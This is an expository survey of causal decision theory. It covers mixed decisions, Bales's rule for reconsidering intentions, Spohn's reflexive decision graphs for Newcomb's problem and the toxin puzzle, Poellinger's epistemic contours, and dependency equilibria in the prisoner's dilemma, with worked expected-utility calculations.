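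Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius cannot avoid regret either. In one example, a game show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees you will not open, and you get an extra $10 for opening box A. At equilibrium, you have an 11/20 chance of opening A, and each box is worth $55. Arntzenius would also value the mixed decision at $55, as an average of the two. But if the host foresees which box you will open, and not just the odds, you are certain to miss the $100. The mixed decision is then worth 11/20 × $10, or $5.50, and you would rather open either box outright.

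The error is to average the values of the acts as they stand at equilibrium. Write U(A | B) for the causal value of A on the supposition that you do B. If M is the mixed decision to do A with probability p and B otherwise, and the predictor tracks the final act, then

U(M | M) = p U(A | A) + (1 − p) U(B | B)

In Murder Lesion, the mixed decision is therefore worth 9/28 × (−16.7), or about −5.4, while shooting and refraining are each worth 0. Plommer concludes that Joyce is right about the probabilities a rational agent ends up with and about permitting either act, but wrong to permit every mixture. Joyce's claim about mixtures holds if you leave the choice to a coin or die unconnected with the lesion, since any mixture is then worth 0 at equilibrium. It fails if people with the lesion are still more likely to end up shooting.

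Carrying out the act you have picked is still a problem. As you begin to pull the trigger, you become more confident that you will shoot, so you prefer to stop. Plommer sees two ways out. Either your probabilities stay fixed until the decision is irrevocable, or you go through with an act that you have come to think is the worse one. The ability to do the second would be a form of binding. A causal agent with this ability could decide on Wednesday to one-box, before a record is made on Thursday, and carry out that decision on Friday without a gunman.

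### Paying for a coin

Gallow tests Joyce's notion of picking with another case in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection that includes Joyce's 2018 chapter on these problems. You must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is 60% reliable has put poison in the vial she expects you to choose. For a tiny fee, you can let a coin decide, and she cannot predict how it will land. The coin gives you a 50% chance of survival, while people who choose for themselves survive only 40% of the time.

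On Joyce's view, you should not pay to use the coin. At equilibrium you think you are equally likely to choose left or right, so each vial has a 50% chance of being safe, and using the coin would not improve your odds. But he thinks paying is worthwhile if you must first decide whether to use the coin, and will choose between left and right later if you decline. Your later choice is then a future event that your present decision allows to happen, and you expect it to match the prediction 60% of the time.

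Gallow finds this hard to accept. In both cases, rational deliberation can end in a picking process biased towards poison, and the picking is still in the future when deliberation ends. He doesn't see why it should matter whether picking follows at once or after another round of deliberation. Joyce can reply that left and right are already available in the single decision, and that neither is worse than the coin by the agent's current probabilities. That reply is faithful to CDT, but it makes 10 percentage points of survival chance depend on how the problem divides up the agent's choices.

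The two-stage case is also an exception to the cutoff, because paying for the coin improves your prospects by causal standards even though the predictor has already made her prediction. Paying prevents your later choice from matching the prediction, which stays the same. An agent facing a Tuesday record in Newcomb's problem cannot profit in this way, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether or not it matches the prediction. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon instead approaches such cases by combining dynamic deliberation with a theory of choice for risk-averse agents.

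### Stopping early and changing one's intention

Armendt agrees with Joyce that Egan has misapplied CDT, but sees no need for Full Information. If your current probabilities favour shooting and you stop deliberating there, you should shoot, but if you deliberate one step further and come to expect a miss, you should refrain. Each recommendation is correct for the beliefs you have at the time. Armendt thinks Egan applies the recommendation for your initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed.

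Full Information does not cover cases where deliberating has drawbacks, and it usually does. You might get tired, or Alfred might leave the room. Finding the exact equilibrium can also be difficult when the payoffs and probabilities are less tidy than in textbook cases. Armendt's practical advice is to recognise that deliberation is heading for a tie and just pick. Joyce would also have you just pick at equilibrium, so they mainly disagree about agents who act before they get there. Joyce could allow for these agents by taking Full Information to require gathering only the evidence they can get without such drawbacks.

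A causal theorist who shares Egan's intuition that you should refrain will want more than permission to pick. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) tries to provide more by applying decision theory to forming intentions rather than to acts. In his example, Lil can press a button that destroys all androids. She gives herself a 1% chance of being an android, and pressing is worth −95 if she is one and 5 if she is not, so forming an intention to press is initially worth 4. But only an android would be likely to press. Once Lil intends to press, she gives herself a 99% chance of being an android, and keeping the intention is worth −94.

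Bales adds a rule about when to reconsider an intention. When you form an intention, the initial stakes are how bad you think it would be to abandon it later. When you might reconsider, the later stakes are how bad you think it would be to keep it. A rational agent reconsiders if the later stakes are much greater than the initial ones, but not if they are much smaller. Lil formed her intention to press for the sake of a world without androids, and now thinks her life is at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. She then has good reason to think she is human, but she keeps her new intention because she formed it to save her life and would be abandoning it for something much less important. If she foresees all this, and changing her mind would leave her slightly worse off, she should intend to refrain from the outset.

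This fits the intuition better than Joyce's verdict does, but the result depends mostly on the rule about stakes. Bales considers a rival rule, under which you should not reconsider an intention because of a change you anticipated when you formed it. Lil knew that intending to press would make her think she was an android, so under that rule she would keep the intention and press. The causal formula alone does not determine which rule to use.

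The rule about stakes supports keeping an intention to one-box only if the initial stakes include the cost of being the kind of agent that will abandon it. If the record is made on Thursday, being that kind of agent on Wednesday would be very costly. But abandoning the intention on Friday costs nothing by causal standards and gains $1,000.

### Why deliberation does not lead to one-boxing

Joyce's account gives a different result from Egan's in Murder Lesion because shooting is better if you lack the lesion and worse if you have it. Joyce also discusses a version in which shooting is better either way. It is still worth 10 without the lesion, but with the lesion it is now worth 1 instead of −30, so

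U(shoot) = 10 − 9 P(lesion)

This is at least 1 whatever the probability of the lesion, while refraining is still worth 0. As you become more confident that you will shoot, you also become more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting looks less attractive. But it always looks better than refraining, so you end up certain that you will shoot.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Let x be the agent's probability that it will one-box. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the probability of a full box is 0.01 + 0.98x, and

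U(one-box) = 10,000 + 980,000x

U(two-box) = 11,000 + 980,000x

An agent that starts out undecided, with x at 0.5, values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Two-boxing is better than the status quo by $1,000x, so any rule that seeks the good lowers x. The first step of Joyce's example rule lowers x only from 50% to about 49.95%, but the agent still ends up certain that it will take both boxes. By then, its expected winnings have fallen from $500,500 to $11,000.

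The agent takes account of all its evidence when estimating its winnings, as Full Information requires. Leaning towards one box makes it more optimistic about the opaque box, but this raises the value of both acts by the same amount and so cannot change their ranking. Armendt's view leads to the same choice, since two-boxing is better whenever the agent might stop deliberating. Likewise, binding on Wednesday against a Tuesday record looks $1,000 worse than staying unbound, however confident the agent becomes that it will bind itself.

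### Pseudo-Newcomb problems

Joyce's 2018 chapter, *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*, separates true Newcomb problems from decisions that merely resemble them. He gives five conditions for a true one. According to Gallow, one is that each act has an associated type of brain state, and the agent is certain that it will perform the act at a later time t1 if and only if it was in that state at an earlier time t0. The agent must also believe that the prediction correlates with its brain state at t0. Joyce's definition excludes cases in which a present choice causes a past prediction.

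This leaves one clear way for a causal agent to one-box in something that looks like Newcomb's problem, which is for its choice to affect what is in the box. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue in the same collection that an agent should regard one-boxing as a cause of the earlier prediction. If they are right, CDT and EDT both favour one-boxing, but the agent does not face a Newcomb problem in Joyce's sense. Binding on Wednesday against a Thursday record also falls outside Joyce's definition, but less controversially, because the agent makes that choice before the predictor examines the agent.

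Failing one of Joyce's conditions is not enough to make one-boxing permissible. Reuben Stern, another contributor, suggests that an agent who thinks it should two-box should also think that its choice may be unpredictable. An agent that believes this does not face a Newcomb problem by Joyce's definition, but as Gallow points out, two-boxing is still better whatever is in the box. For a causal agent, one-boxing is permissible only if it raises the probability of a full box by at least 0.001, the same break-even figure as for binding. Murder Lesion and the poisoned vials allow the agent to pick because their acts tie at equilibrium, but one-boxing and two-boxing never tie when the agent cannot control what is in the box.

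### Probabilities for one's own acts

All these calculations assume that an agent can assign probabilities to its acts while still deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn denied this in 1977, and Isaac Levi later put the denial into a slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Liu and Price defend the slogan as a special case of the "transparency" of first-person reflection on one's present states of mind. On their view, I can answer whether I will shoot only by considering whether to shoot, not by looking for evidence about my inclinations as an observer would. If they are right, an agent cannot start deliberating from a 24% chance that it will shoot.

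Joyce rejects the slogan in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* He argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and that Newcomb problems are therefore genuine counterexamples to EDT. This freedom is in slight tension with the later view that an agent's evaluations should determine its act probabilities step by step, although one could say that the evaluations constrain what a fully informed agent will want to believe.

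If Spohn and Levi are right, that threatens Joyce's answer to Murder Lesion but not the case for two-boxing. Even without an opinion about what it will do, an agent can see that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Spohn nevertheless later defended one-boxing on causal grounds by adding decision nodes to the agent's causal model. These nodes represent the mental states that cause the agent's acts.

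## Spohn's reflexive decision models

Spohn developed his own version of CDT in 1976, and for many years he was an "ardent two-boxer" who accepted the usual reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. He later found that reply self-pitying. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal theorist should take only the opaque box. In Spohn's view, the standard causal model includes the act of taking the boxes but leaves out the decision that causes it.

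A decision can have effects that the act does not. For example, it may show in someone's face or brain before they act. An agent that takes these effects into account may decide differently from one that considers only the effects of its acts.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his argument is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening, a scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The scientist checks your intention with a mind-reading "cerebroscope", and the reward depends only on the reading, so you keep the money even if you don't drink. But you already know in the evening that you will have no reason to drink at noon, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

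Spohn represents the puzzle as a graph in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for causal influence. Action nodes represent what the agent does, and occurrence nodes represent other events. In the simplest graph, TP1, one arrow runs from drinking to how the agent feels and another from the cerebroscope's reading to the reward. No arrow connects drinking with the reading, so the agent is better off not drinking.

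This graph does not show your intention. To include it, Spohn adds a decision node, a variable for the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes the act. He calls a graph with such nodes reflexive, because the agent represents its own mind in it. In the reflexive graph TP1*, you decide at noon, and your decision affects only whether you drink. In TP2*, you decide before midnight, and your decision also affects the reading.

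Suppose that the sickness is as bad as losing $500, and that the cerebroscope is right 99% of the time. In the evening, the causal values are:

U(decide to drink) = 0.99 × 10,000 − 500 = 9,400

U(decide not to drink) = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

If you leave the decision until noon, the reading is already fixed and drinking costs you $500. Spohn points out that the scientist asked for an early decision, so TP2* is the right graph. A rational person decides in the evening to drink the toxin and drinks it at noon without further thought.

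For Spohn, being decided includes intending to stick to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. If you reconsidered at noon, you would be making a late decision, and by causal standards you would not drink the toxin. Spohn supports this notion of decision with everyday examples, such as going to bed with a plan and carrying it out in the morning, or deciding months ahead where to go on holiday. But such plans usually still look good when the time comes, whereas drinking the toxin will look bad at noon even if everything has gone as expected. Spohn assumes that a rational person can bind herself just by deciding. His examples show that a decision can come long before the act, but not that she will stand by it once it has served its purpose.

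### Newcomb's problem with a decision node

Spohn compares four graphs of Newcomb's problem. In all of them, the act and the prediction both affect how much money the agent gets, so the table lists only the other arrows.

| Graph | Other arrows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| NP1 | None | Both boxes |
| NP2 | Act → prediction | One box |
| NP1* | Earlier factor → prediction; earlier factor → decision; decision → act | Both boxes |
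| NP2* | Decision → prediction; decision → act | One box |

NP1 is the standard causal picture. If NP2 were correct, everyone would agree that one-boxing is rational, but its arrow from the act to the prediction looks like backward causation, which Spohn considers absurd.

NP1* comes from Ellery Eells's 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. Eells asked why the act and the prediction match so well when neither causes the other. A principle of Hans Reichenbach's implies that they must have a common cause. Eells reasoned that this cause can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent that is aware of these therefore learns nothing more about the cause from its own act. The probability of a full box is then the same for both acts, so even an evidential theorist should take both boxes.

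Spohn finds this argument convincing for the graph Eells drew. But he suggests that the common cause might be the decision itself, as in NP2*. Deciding to one-box then has the same $979,000 advantage as binding on Wednesday against a Thursday record, but without needing a gunman.

The concession to Eells limits the argument's scope. If the predictor relies on a gene or on the agent's upbringing, the common cause lies upstream of the decision, and the agent should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Nozick does not specify what evidence the predictor uses, so his story leaves open which graph is right. If the predictor uses both kinds of evidence, deciding to one-box is worthwhile as long as the decision itself raises the probability of a full box by at least 0.001.

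### Three smoking cases

Spohn illustrates the difference with three stories about smoking. In the first, which is true, smoking causes cancer. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the third, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke itself causes cancer.

Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and the harmful factor raises the probability of cancer from 5% to 20%.

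| Cause of cancer | What smoking or deciding to smoke changes | Net value | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smoking raises the risk by 15 points | 1 − 15 = −14 | Abstain |
| A gene | Neither the desire nor smoking changes the risk | 1 | Smoke |
| The desire to smoke | Forming the desire raises the risk by 15 points | 1 − 15 = −14 | Do not form the desire, and so abstain |

In the gene case, someone who wants to smoke may well have the gene, but abstaining would not remove it. This case has the structure of NP1*. When the desire causes cancer, the case has the structure of NP2*, and Spohn says a rational person would not even have the desire.

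Whether Spohn's advice makes sense depends on what counts as a desire. If it is a craving you already have, the damage is already done, and abstaining helps no more than it does in the gene case. The advice makes sense if the desire is a settled, all-things-considered preference for smoking that you have not yet formed. But it is not obvious that you can choose whether to form it. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn denies that we choose desires as we choose meals from a menu, although he thinks we can influence them in rational ways.

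Spohn's reflexive graphs do not avoid the problem raised by Egan's Murder Lesion example. Like the gene in the gene case, the lesion is upstream of the decision, so Spohn's approach implies that the agent should shoot unless it has other evidence about the lesion.

### No probabilities for acts

Spohn regards his theory as causal because it retains two principles he considers characteristic of CDT. The first, "no probabilities for acts", is his 1977 claim that a model of a decision should not contain the agent's probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. These probabilities play no part in working out which act is best. He also argued that betting odds can't reveal them. If you would win enough by betting that you will do something, you will take the bet and then do it, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

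The second principle, "acts are exogenous", means that acts have no causes in the model. It follows from the first principle. In a Bayesian network, which combines a causal graph with probabilities, every variable has a probability conditional on its direct causes. An act with causes would need such a probability, which the first principle rules out. An outside observer can have probabilities for the agent's acts, so to turn the observer's network into a model for the agent, we have to delete the arrows into the acts and the acts' probabilities. Spohn calls this truncation and credits a similar procedure to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

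To see how it works, let X be the earlier factor in Eells's graph, D the decision, A the act, P the prediction and M the money. The observer calculates the probability of a whole course of events as

p(X) × p(D | X) × p(A | D) × p(P | X) × p(M | A, P)

Truncation removes p(A | D) and sets A to the act under consideration. The remaining terms give the prediction the same probability for either act, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

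Both principles seem to clash with how people think about their future acts. For instance, we make plans that depend on what happens. Spohn gives the example of having lost his glasses. It would be best to search the office if he left them in the office and the fridge if he left them in the fridge, but he can't follow this plan because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can make its acts depend only on what it will know at the time, and Spohn thinks it will always know its own beliefs and desires. In *Strategic Rationality*, he likewise argued that strategies should make future acts depend on future decision situations.

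People also predict their own behaviour. I can be confident that I will brush my teeth tonight, but only because I expect it to seem sensible then. Planning an act and predicting it both involve thinking about the state of mind that will cause it, so both need decision nodes. In his later talk, Spohn therefore applies the first principle only to the acts you are now deciding on. You can predict those too, but the prediction follows from your decision and adds nothing to it. Joyce, by contrast, counts such predictions as evidence.

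### Removing the decision node

A reflexive decision model has probabilities for everything, including the agent's acts and decisions. Spohn has to show how it can still satisfy the two principles.

In such a model, each act has exactly one direct cause, a decision node. From the agent's point of view, there can't be two decisions about the same act, because expecting to decide again means the agent hasn't decided yet. A decision can govern several acts and come long before them. It can also have effects besides the acts, and Spohn says his entire argument "stands and falls" with this possibility.

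Spohn places the agent at the first decision node and adds a self-knowledge condition, p(δ₀) = 1, where δ₀ is the agent's actual decision situation. The agent is therefore certain of its own beliefs, desires and intentions. But δ₀ now seems to be both the whole model and one possible value of a variable inside it. Spohn avoids this circularity by identifying δ₀ with a smaller model, which he calls the truncated reduction and obtains by removing the first decision node and then truncating the graph.

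Removing a variable from a causal graph can create new arrows. If a removed variable linked a cause to an effect, an arrow from the cause to the effect takes its place. If it was a common cause of two events, the ordinary rule is to draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, since the events are still correlated. An arrow in the smaller graph may therefore stand for a common cause that the graph leaves out.

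The ordinary rule leads to two-boxing when applied to NP2*. The decision causes both the prediction and the act, and the prediction comes first, so removing the decision creates an arrow from the prediction to the act. Truncation then deletes this arrow because it points at an act. That leaves NP1, in which the agent should take both boxes.

Spohn therefore modifies the rule for decision nodes. When he removes one, the new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effect, even if that effect came first. In NP2*, this creates an arrow from the act to the prediction, which Spohn describes as a "shadow arrow" left behind by the common cause. Truncation does not remove this arrow, because it points away from the act, and the result is NP2. One-boxing now has the higher conditional expected utility, although no effect in the reflexive graph precedes its cause.

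Spohn defends the change by arguing that the timing of a side effect should make no difference. A second cerebroscope might detect traces of your evening decision an hour after you drink the toxin. The ordinary rule would then remove the arrow between drinking and the first reading but keep the arrow between drinking and the second, even though your decision is a cause of both.

That is a good reason to treat the readings alike, but we could also do so by deleting both arrows. If somebody forced you to drink at noon, neither reading would change, so by Pearl's interventionist standard drinking influences neither of them. Spohn keeps both arrows so that the smaller model retains the information relevant to the decision. An agent needs this information while it is still making the decision, but not when it is only choosing whether to carry it out.

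The self-knowledge condition causes a related difficulty because an agent that is certain of its decision learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, in NP2* as in Eells's graph. To prevent this, Spohn removes the certainty, and every probability that follows from it, before the agent calculates which act is best. This is reasonable while the agent is still deciding, since it can't use its conclusion as a premise, but it is harder to justify if the agent decided before the prediction.

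### Decided all along

In the toxin puzzle you have an evening to decide, but in Newcomb's problem people often hear about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He suggests that you may begin to deliberate only when you are standing in front of the boxes, and discover by deliberating that you were committed to one-boxing all along. In his view, you were decided early "simply by being rational", and the predictor could observe your consistent rationality. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part.

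In its defence, he compares commitments with beliefs. You have probably believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Reflection can likewise reveal that you had already made up your mind about what to do.

The comparison supports something weaker than Spohn needs. Your values and habits of reasoning may settle what you would decide if shown the boxes, just as what you know about polar bears and Africa settles how you would answer if asked. But this is only a disposition to reach a decision. In the toxin puzzle, being decided also involved refusing to reconsider, and you can't refuse to reconsider a question you have never considered. If a disposition is enough for Newcomb's problem, Spohn is using a weaker notion of decision, and the toxin drinker's resolve lends it little support.

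Discovering a decision also differs from making one, because a decision you discover was already settled. Suppose you deliberate in front of the boxes and discover that you were committed to two-boxing all along. Spohn would have to say that you had not been fully rational. But the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty, and switching to one-boxing would cost you $1,000. If you switched, you would make a new decision that the predictor's evidence does not reflect.

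Spohn's own change of mind is an example. A predictor who examined him in 1980 would have found a convinced two-boxer with a worked-out theory. When he later became a one-boxer, he could say that he had been mistaken about what rationality required, but he had still been a two-boxer in 1980 and would not have received the million.

Spohn's formal conditions raise a further problem for somebody already standing in front of the boxes. Every variable in the model has a definite time, and the model describes the agent at the time of the first decision node. If the decision comes before the prediction, as it does in NP2*, the model describes the agent at that earlier time. For the person in front of the boxes, the early decision is in the past, and anything still undecided belongs to a later node that does not affect the prediction. Spohn can reply that a rational person has nothing left to decide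 by then. This may be true, but it describes what such a person will do and gives no advice to somebody who is unsure.

### Whether the theory is still causal

A critic could object that Spohn's theory is no longer CDT, because NP2 makes the earlier prediction relevant to the choice of act, which usually marks a theory as evidential. Spohn answers that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since Eells, an evidential theorist, recommended it. He also denies that correlations matter in general, and would let the person with the smoker's gene smoke. He counts a correlation between an act and an earlier event only if the decision itself is their common cause, and in that case all the arrows in the reflexive graph are ordinary causal ones.

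Spohn's advice is good for an agent that has yet to decide, and for that agent it is orthodox CDT. If the options are decisions rather than acts, Lewis's formula also favours deciding to one-box, because the decision causally influences what goes into the box.

The shadow arrow in NP2 is harder to defend as part of a causal theory. In his later talk, Spohn says CDT differs from EDT because it treats acts as evidence only for their causal consequences. The prediction is not a consequence of the act in the ordinary sense. But Spohn defines causal dependence relative to a set of variables, and the prediction does depend on the act relative to a set that leaves out the decision.

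If this is enough to make the arrow causal, Spohn's distinction between the smoking cases is hard to maintain. The gene in the second case is a common cause of the desire and, later, of cancer, so if we leave it out, Spohn's ordinary rule gives an arrow from the desire to cancer. The graph is then the same as when the desire causes cancer, and Spohn's method would recommend abstaining.

Spohn can say that an agent that knows about the gene should include it in its graph, since he treats smaller graphs only as a guide to larger ones. But then an agent that knows about its decision should include that too. In the larger graph, the decision, not the act, influences the prediction. The causal case for one-boxing therefore depends on making the decision early, and the shadow arrow adds nothing to it.

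### Poellinger's undirected links

In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) offers another route to one-boxing, which he considers more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's story. He adds non-causal knowledge to causal graphs using links he calls epistemic contours.

In his dissertation, Poellinger interprets Spohn's decision node broadly. It may consist of the agent's beliefs, prior knowledge and rational principles, including some that the agent is unaware of but the predictor knows about. This reading makes it easier to believe that the node existed before the prediction. It also makes the node less like a decision, since people do not usually decide to have the principles by which they reason.

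An epistemic contour is an undirected link between two variables that pairs each value of one with exactly one value of the other. Setting one of the variables removes the arrows into it as usual but leaves the contour intact, so the other variable changes to match. A contour might link descriptions of the same event from two different sciences, because nobody could change what one describes without changing what the other describes.

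If a contour links the act to the prediction, choosing to one-box also fixes the prediction as one-boxing, and the agent gets the million even if it did not decide early. Under Poellinger's test, a contour is admissible if merging the variables it links does not create a causal loop. The contour in Newcomb's problem passes because the merged variable only determines the money. In the transparent version, a contour would fail if the agent's choice depends on what it sees. The prediction then affects what is in the box, which affects the act, so merging the act with the prediction creates a loop.

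A one-to-one link is best suited to a perfect predictor. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the act and the prediction sometimes differ, so the graph would need another variable for the errors. It is also doubtful that the link belongs in the graph, because the act and the prediction are different events at different times. If somebody unexpectedly grabbed the agent's arm on Friday and made it take both boxes, the earlier prediction would stay the same. A causal theorist would therefore want an independent reason to think that an intervention on the act can't separate it from the prediction. Poellinger avoids Spohn's doubtful claim about early decisions, but has to rely on a connection that is not causal.

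### Choosing when to decide

Spohn later developed his theory in a research project at the University of Konstanz. The project summary, *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, distinguishes three kinds of rationality. Anticipatory rationality concerns how to act when you expect your decision situation to change, and sensitive rationality concerns the side effects of being in a decision situation, as in the toxin puzzle. Commissive rationality concerns the choice of when to decide. People can commit early or wait as long as possible, and the project aims to explain when it might be rational to commit.

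The toxin puzzle shows what is at stake. With the earlier figures, deciding in the evening to drink is worth $9,400, while leaving the matter until noon is worth only $100, because you can foresee that you will not drink. But suppose there is a probability h that you will learn in the morning that you are allergic to the toxin, and that drinking it would do you a further $100,000 worth of harm. If your decision really excludes reconsideration, you will drink it anyway, so deciding early is worth

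9,400 − 100,000h

This is better than waiting only if h is below 9.3%. A decision that allowed for allergies would be better still, but you would have to foresee the exception and the cerebroscope would have to accept it.

In 2012, Spohn had no general rule for problems with several decisions, and doubted that anybody did. He did not need one for Newcomb's problem or the toxin puzzle, because his model of each contains only one decision and one act. For problems with several decisions, he wanted to combine elements of sophisticated and resolute choice. In sophisticated choice, which economists usually recommend, you predict what you will want later and pick the best plan compatible with it. In resolute choice, you stick to the plan that looked best at the start.

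Spohn later proposed that people should also evaluate the points of view from which they might decide. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he says that learning usually leads to a better point of view and that forgetting or addiction leads to a worse one. By the time of his talk on free will, he had turned this idea into a precise rule that he calls reflective choice.

It is unclear whether such an evaluation would favour drinking the toxin. At noon you have forgotten nothing, your desires are the same, and you may know more than you did the evening before. On the usual ranking, noon is therefore at least as good a point of view, and at noon you prefer not to drink. To defend drinking, Spohn must also claim that an early decision can settle the matter even if you would prefer otherwise from a later point of view that is at least as good.

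Spohn describes precommitment as letting other people see early that one is determined. He points out that people reveal their states of mind through speech, gestures, facial expressions and emotions, as well as through their later actions. The structure of NP2* may therefore be common in social life even if perfect predictors and cerebroscopes are not.

But the choice of when to decide is itself made at a particular time. Someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction can no longer choose to decide early, so Spohn still needs the claim that this person had been decided all along. In 2003, Spohn had already extended his reflexive models to the prisoner's dilemma to defend cooperation between players who meet only once.

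## Dependency equilibria in games

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem gets more by two-boxing whatever the predictor has predicted. But in the prisoner's dilemma, each player is both an agent and a predictor of the other.

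The argument for cooperating appears in Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003). His main worry was repeated play. If the players know how many rounds there will be, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one. They will defect then whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. Spohn thought that this result refuted the underlying theory of rationality, and that the theory should be fixed in the single-round case. He first defined an equilibrium in which the players' acts can be correlated, then looked for a causal explanation of the correlation.

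### The definition

Suppose Ann chooses from acts a_1, ..., a_m and Bob from acts b_1, ..., b_n. Let u be Ann's utility function and p a joint probability distribution over their pairs of acts, which represents what the players believe. In a dependency equilibrium, every act with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on that act. For Ann, this means that for every a_i with positive probability and every alternative a_j,

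Σ_k p(b_k | a_i) u(a_i, b_k) ≥ Σ_k p(b_k | a_j) u(a_j, b_k)

The corresponding condition must hold for Bob.

If a_j has probability zero, the right-hand side is undefined. Spohn's official definition therefore approaches p through a sequence of distributions p_1, p_2, ..., each of which gives every pair of acts a positive probability. The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if and only if there is such a sequence with lim p_r = p and, for every a_i with p(a_i) > 0 and every a_j,

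lim Σ_k p_r(b_k | a_i) u(a_i, b_k) ≥ lim Σ_k p_r(b_k | a_j) u(a_j, b_k)

with the same condition for Bob. One suitable sequence is enough. An undated manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, *Dependency Equilibria*, gives an essentially equivalent definition without limits. It uses Popper measures, which treat conditional probabilities as basic and can therefore define them even when the condition has probability zero.

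### Nash and correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are probabilistically independent, and neither player can do better by changing only their own act. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows dependence. One can picture a mediator who draws a pair of acts from p and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying:

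Σ_k p(b_k | a_i) u(a_i, b_k) ≥ Σ_k p(b_k | a_i) u(a_j, b_k)

This differs from the condition for a dependency equilibrium only in the last probability, which is conditional on a_i instead of a_j. If the mediator tells Ann to play a_i and she considers playing a_j instead, she keeps the beliefs about Bob that the message gave her. In a dependency equilibrium, she asks what Bob would probably be doing if she were playing a_j.

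Aumann's comparison is the one a causal decision maker would make, since disobeying the mediator does not affect Bob's act. With this comparison, a mediator can't get the players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ann does better by defecting whatever the mediator has told Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium.

### Cooperation and defection both pass

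Now suppose that Ann and Bob are certain to cooperate. Ann expects 3 from cooperating. If b is the limiting probability that Bob cooperates if she defects, she expects from defecting

5b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 4b

The same goes for Bob, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium when b is at most 1/2.

To see how b can be this low when both players are certain to cooperate, give each player a small probability ε of defecting:

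| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1 − ε(1 + b) | εb |
| Ann defects | εb | ε(1 − b) |

As ε shrinks to zero, mutual cooperation becomes certain, but the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann defects remains b. If b is close to 0, Bob nearly always defects when Ann does, so defecting is worth little more than 1 to her. If their defections were independent, b would be 1 − ε and defecting would be worth almost 5. Cooperation therefore depends on what the players believe about a defection that neither expects.

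Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Ann expects 1 from defecting and 3a from cooperating, where a is the probability that Bob cooperates if she does, so the equilibrium requires a to be at most 1/3. Independent lapses are enough to meet this condition because they make a close to 0. One-sided defection is not a dependency equilibrium, because the lone cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

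There are also equilibria in which the players are unsure what they will do. If each cooperates with overall probability x, cooperating and defecting are equally good when

a = (1 + 3x)/(3 + x) and b = 2x/(3 + x)

At x = 1/2, for instance, a is 5/7, b is 2/7, and both acts are worth about 2.14. Their value rises from 1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1. Spohn found a similar family of equilibria for payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1.

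Spohn and colleagues prove a general result that explains why mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. If a combination of acts gives every player at least as much as some dependency equilibrium does, then it is a dependency equilibrium too. We construct the required beliefs by making the new combination certain and using the old equilibrium to describe what happens if someone departs from the new combination. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who departs from mutual cooperation should expect mutual defection. No player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium can be less than the amount they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 in this game.

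### Entangled decision situations

Spohn first thought of these equilibria in 1982 but dismissed them as nonsense because they seemed to require Ann's and Bob's acts to cause each other. His reflexive models later led him to another explanation, in which the dependence is between the players' decision situations, the states of belief and desire that cause their acts. He draws a double arrow between Ann's decision node and Bob's, and a single arrow from each node to that player's act. Each node covers a period of time during which influence can flow back and forth, so the double arrow is not a causal loop.

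Newcomb's predictor only wants to predict correctly, but Ann cares about her own payoff. If she saw that Bob had firmly decided to cooperate, she could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Spohn accepts that she would defect if she were only the predictor and Bob only the agent. Each player's willingness to cooperate must therefore influence the other's while both are still deciding.

A shared history could produce this kind of dependence. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two criminals in the original story have committed many crimes together. They have had plenty of chances to form "entangled" beliefs, on which their choices are probabilistically dependent, and need not give these up when the police separate them. Players could also learn such beliefs by recording how often each combination of acts occurs, instead of only what the other player does. Suppose that in 100 earlier rounds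 both cooperated 60 times, both defected 30 times, and each defected alone 5 times. Going by these frequencies, cooperating is worth 3 × 60/65, or about 2.77, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 5/35, or about 1.57.

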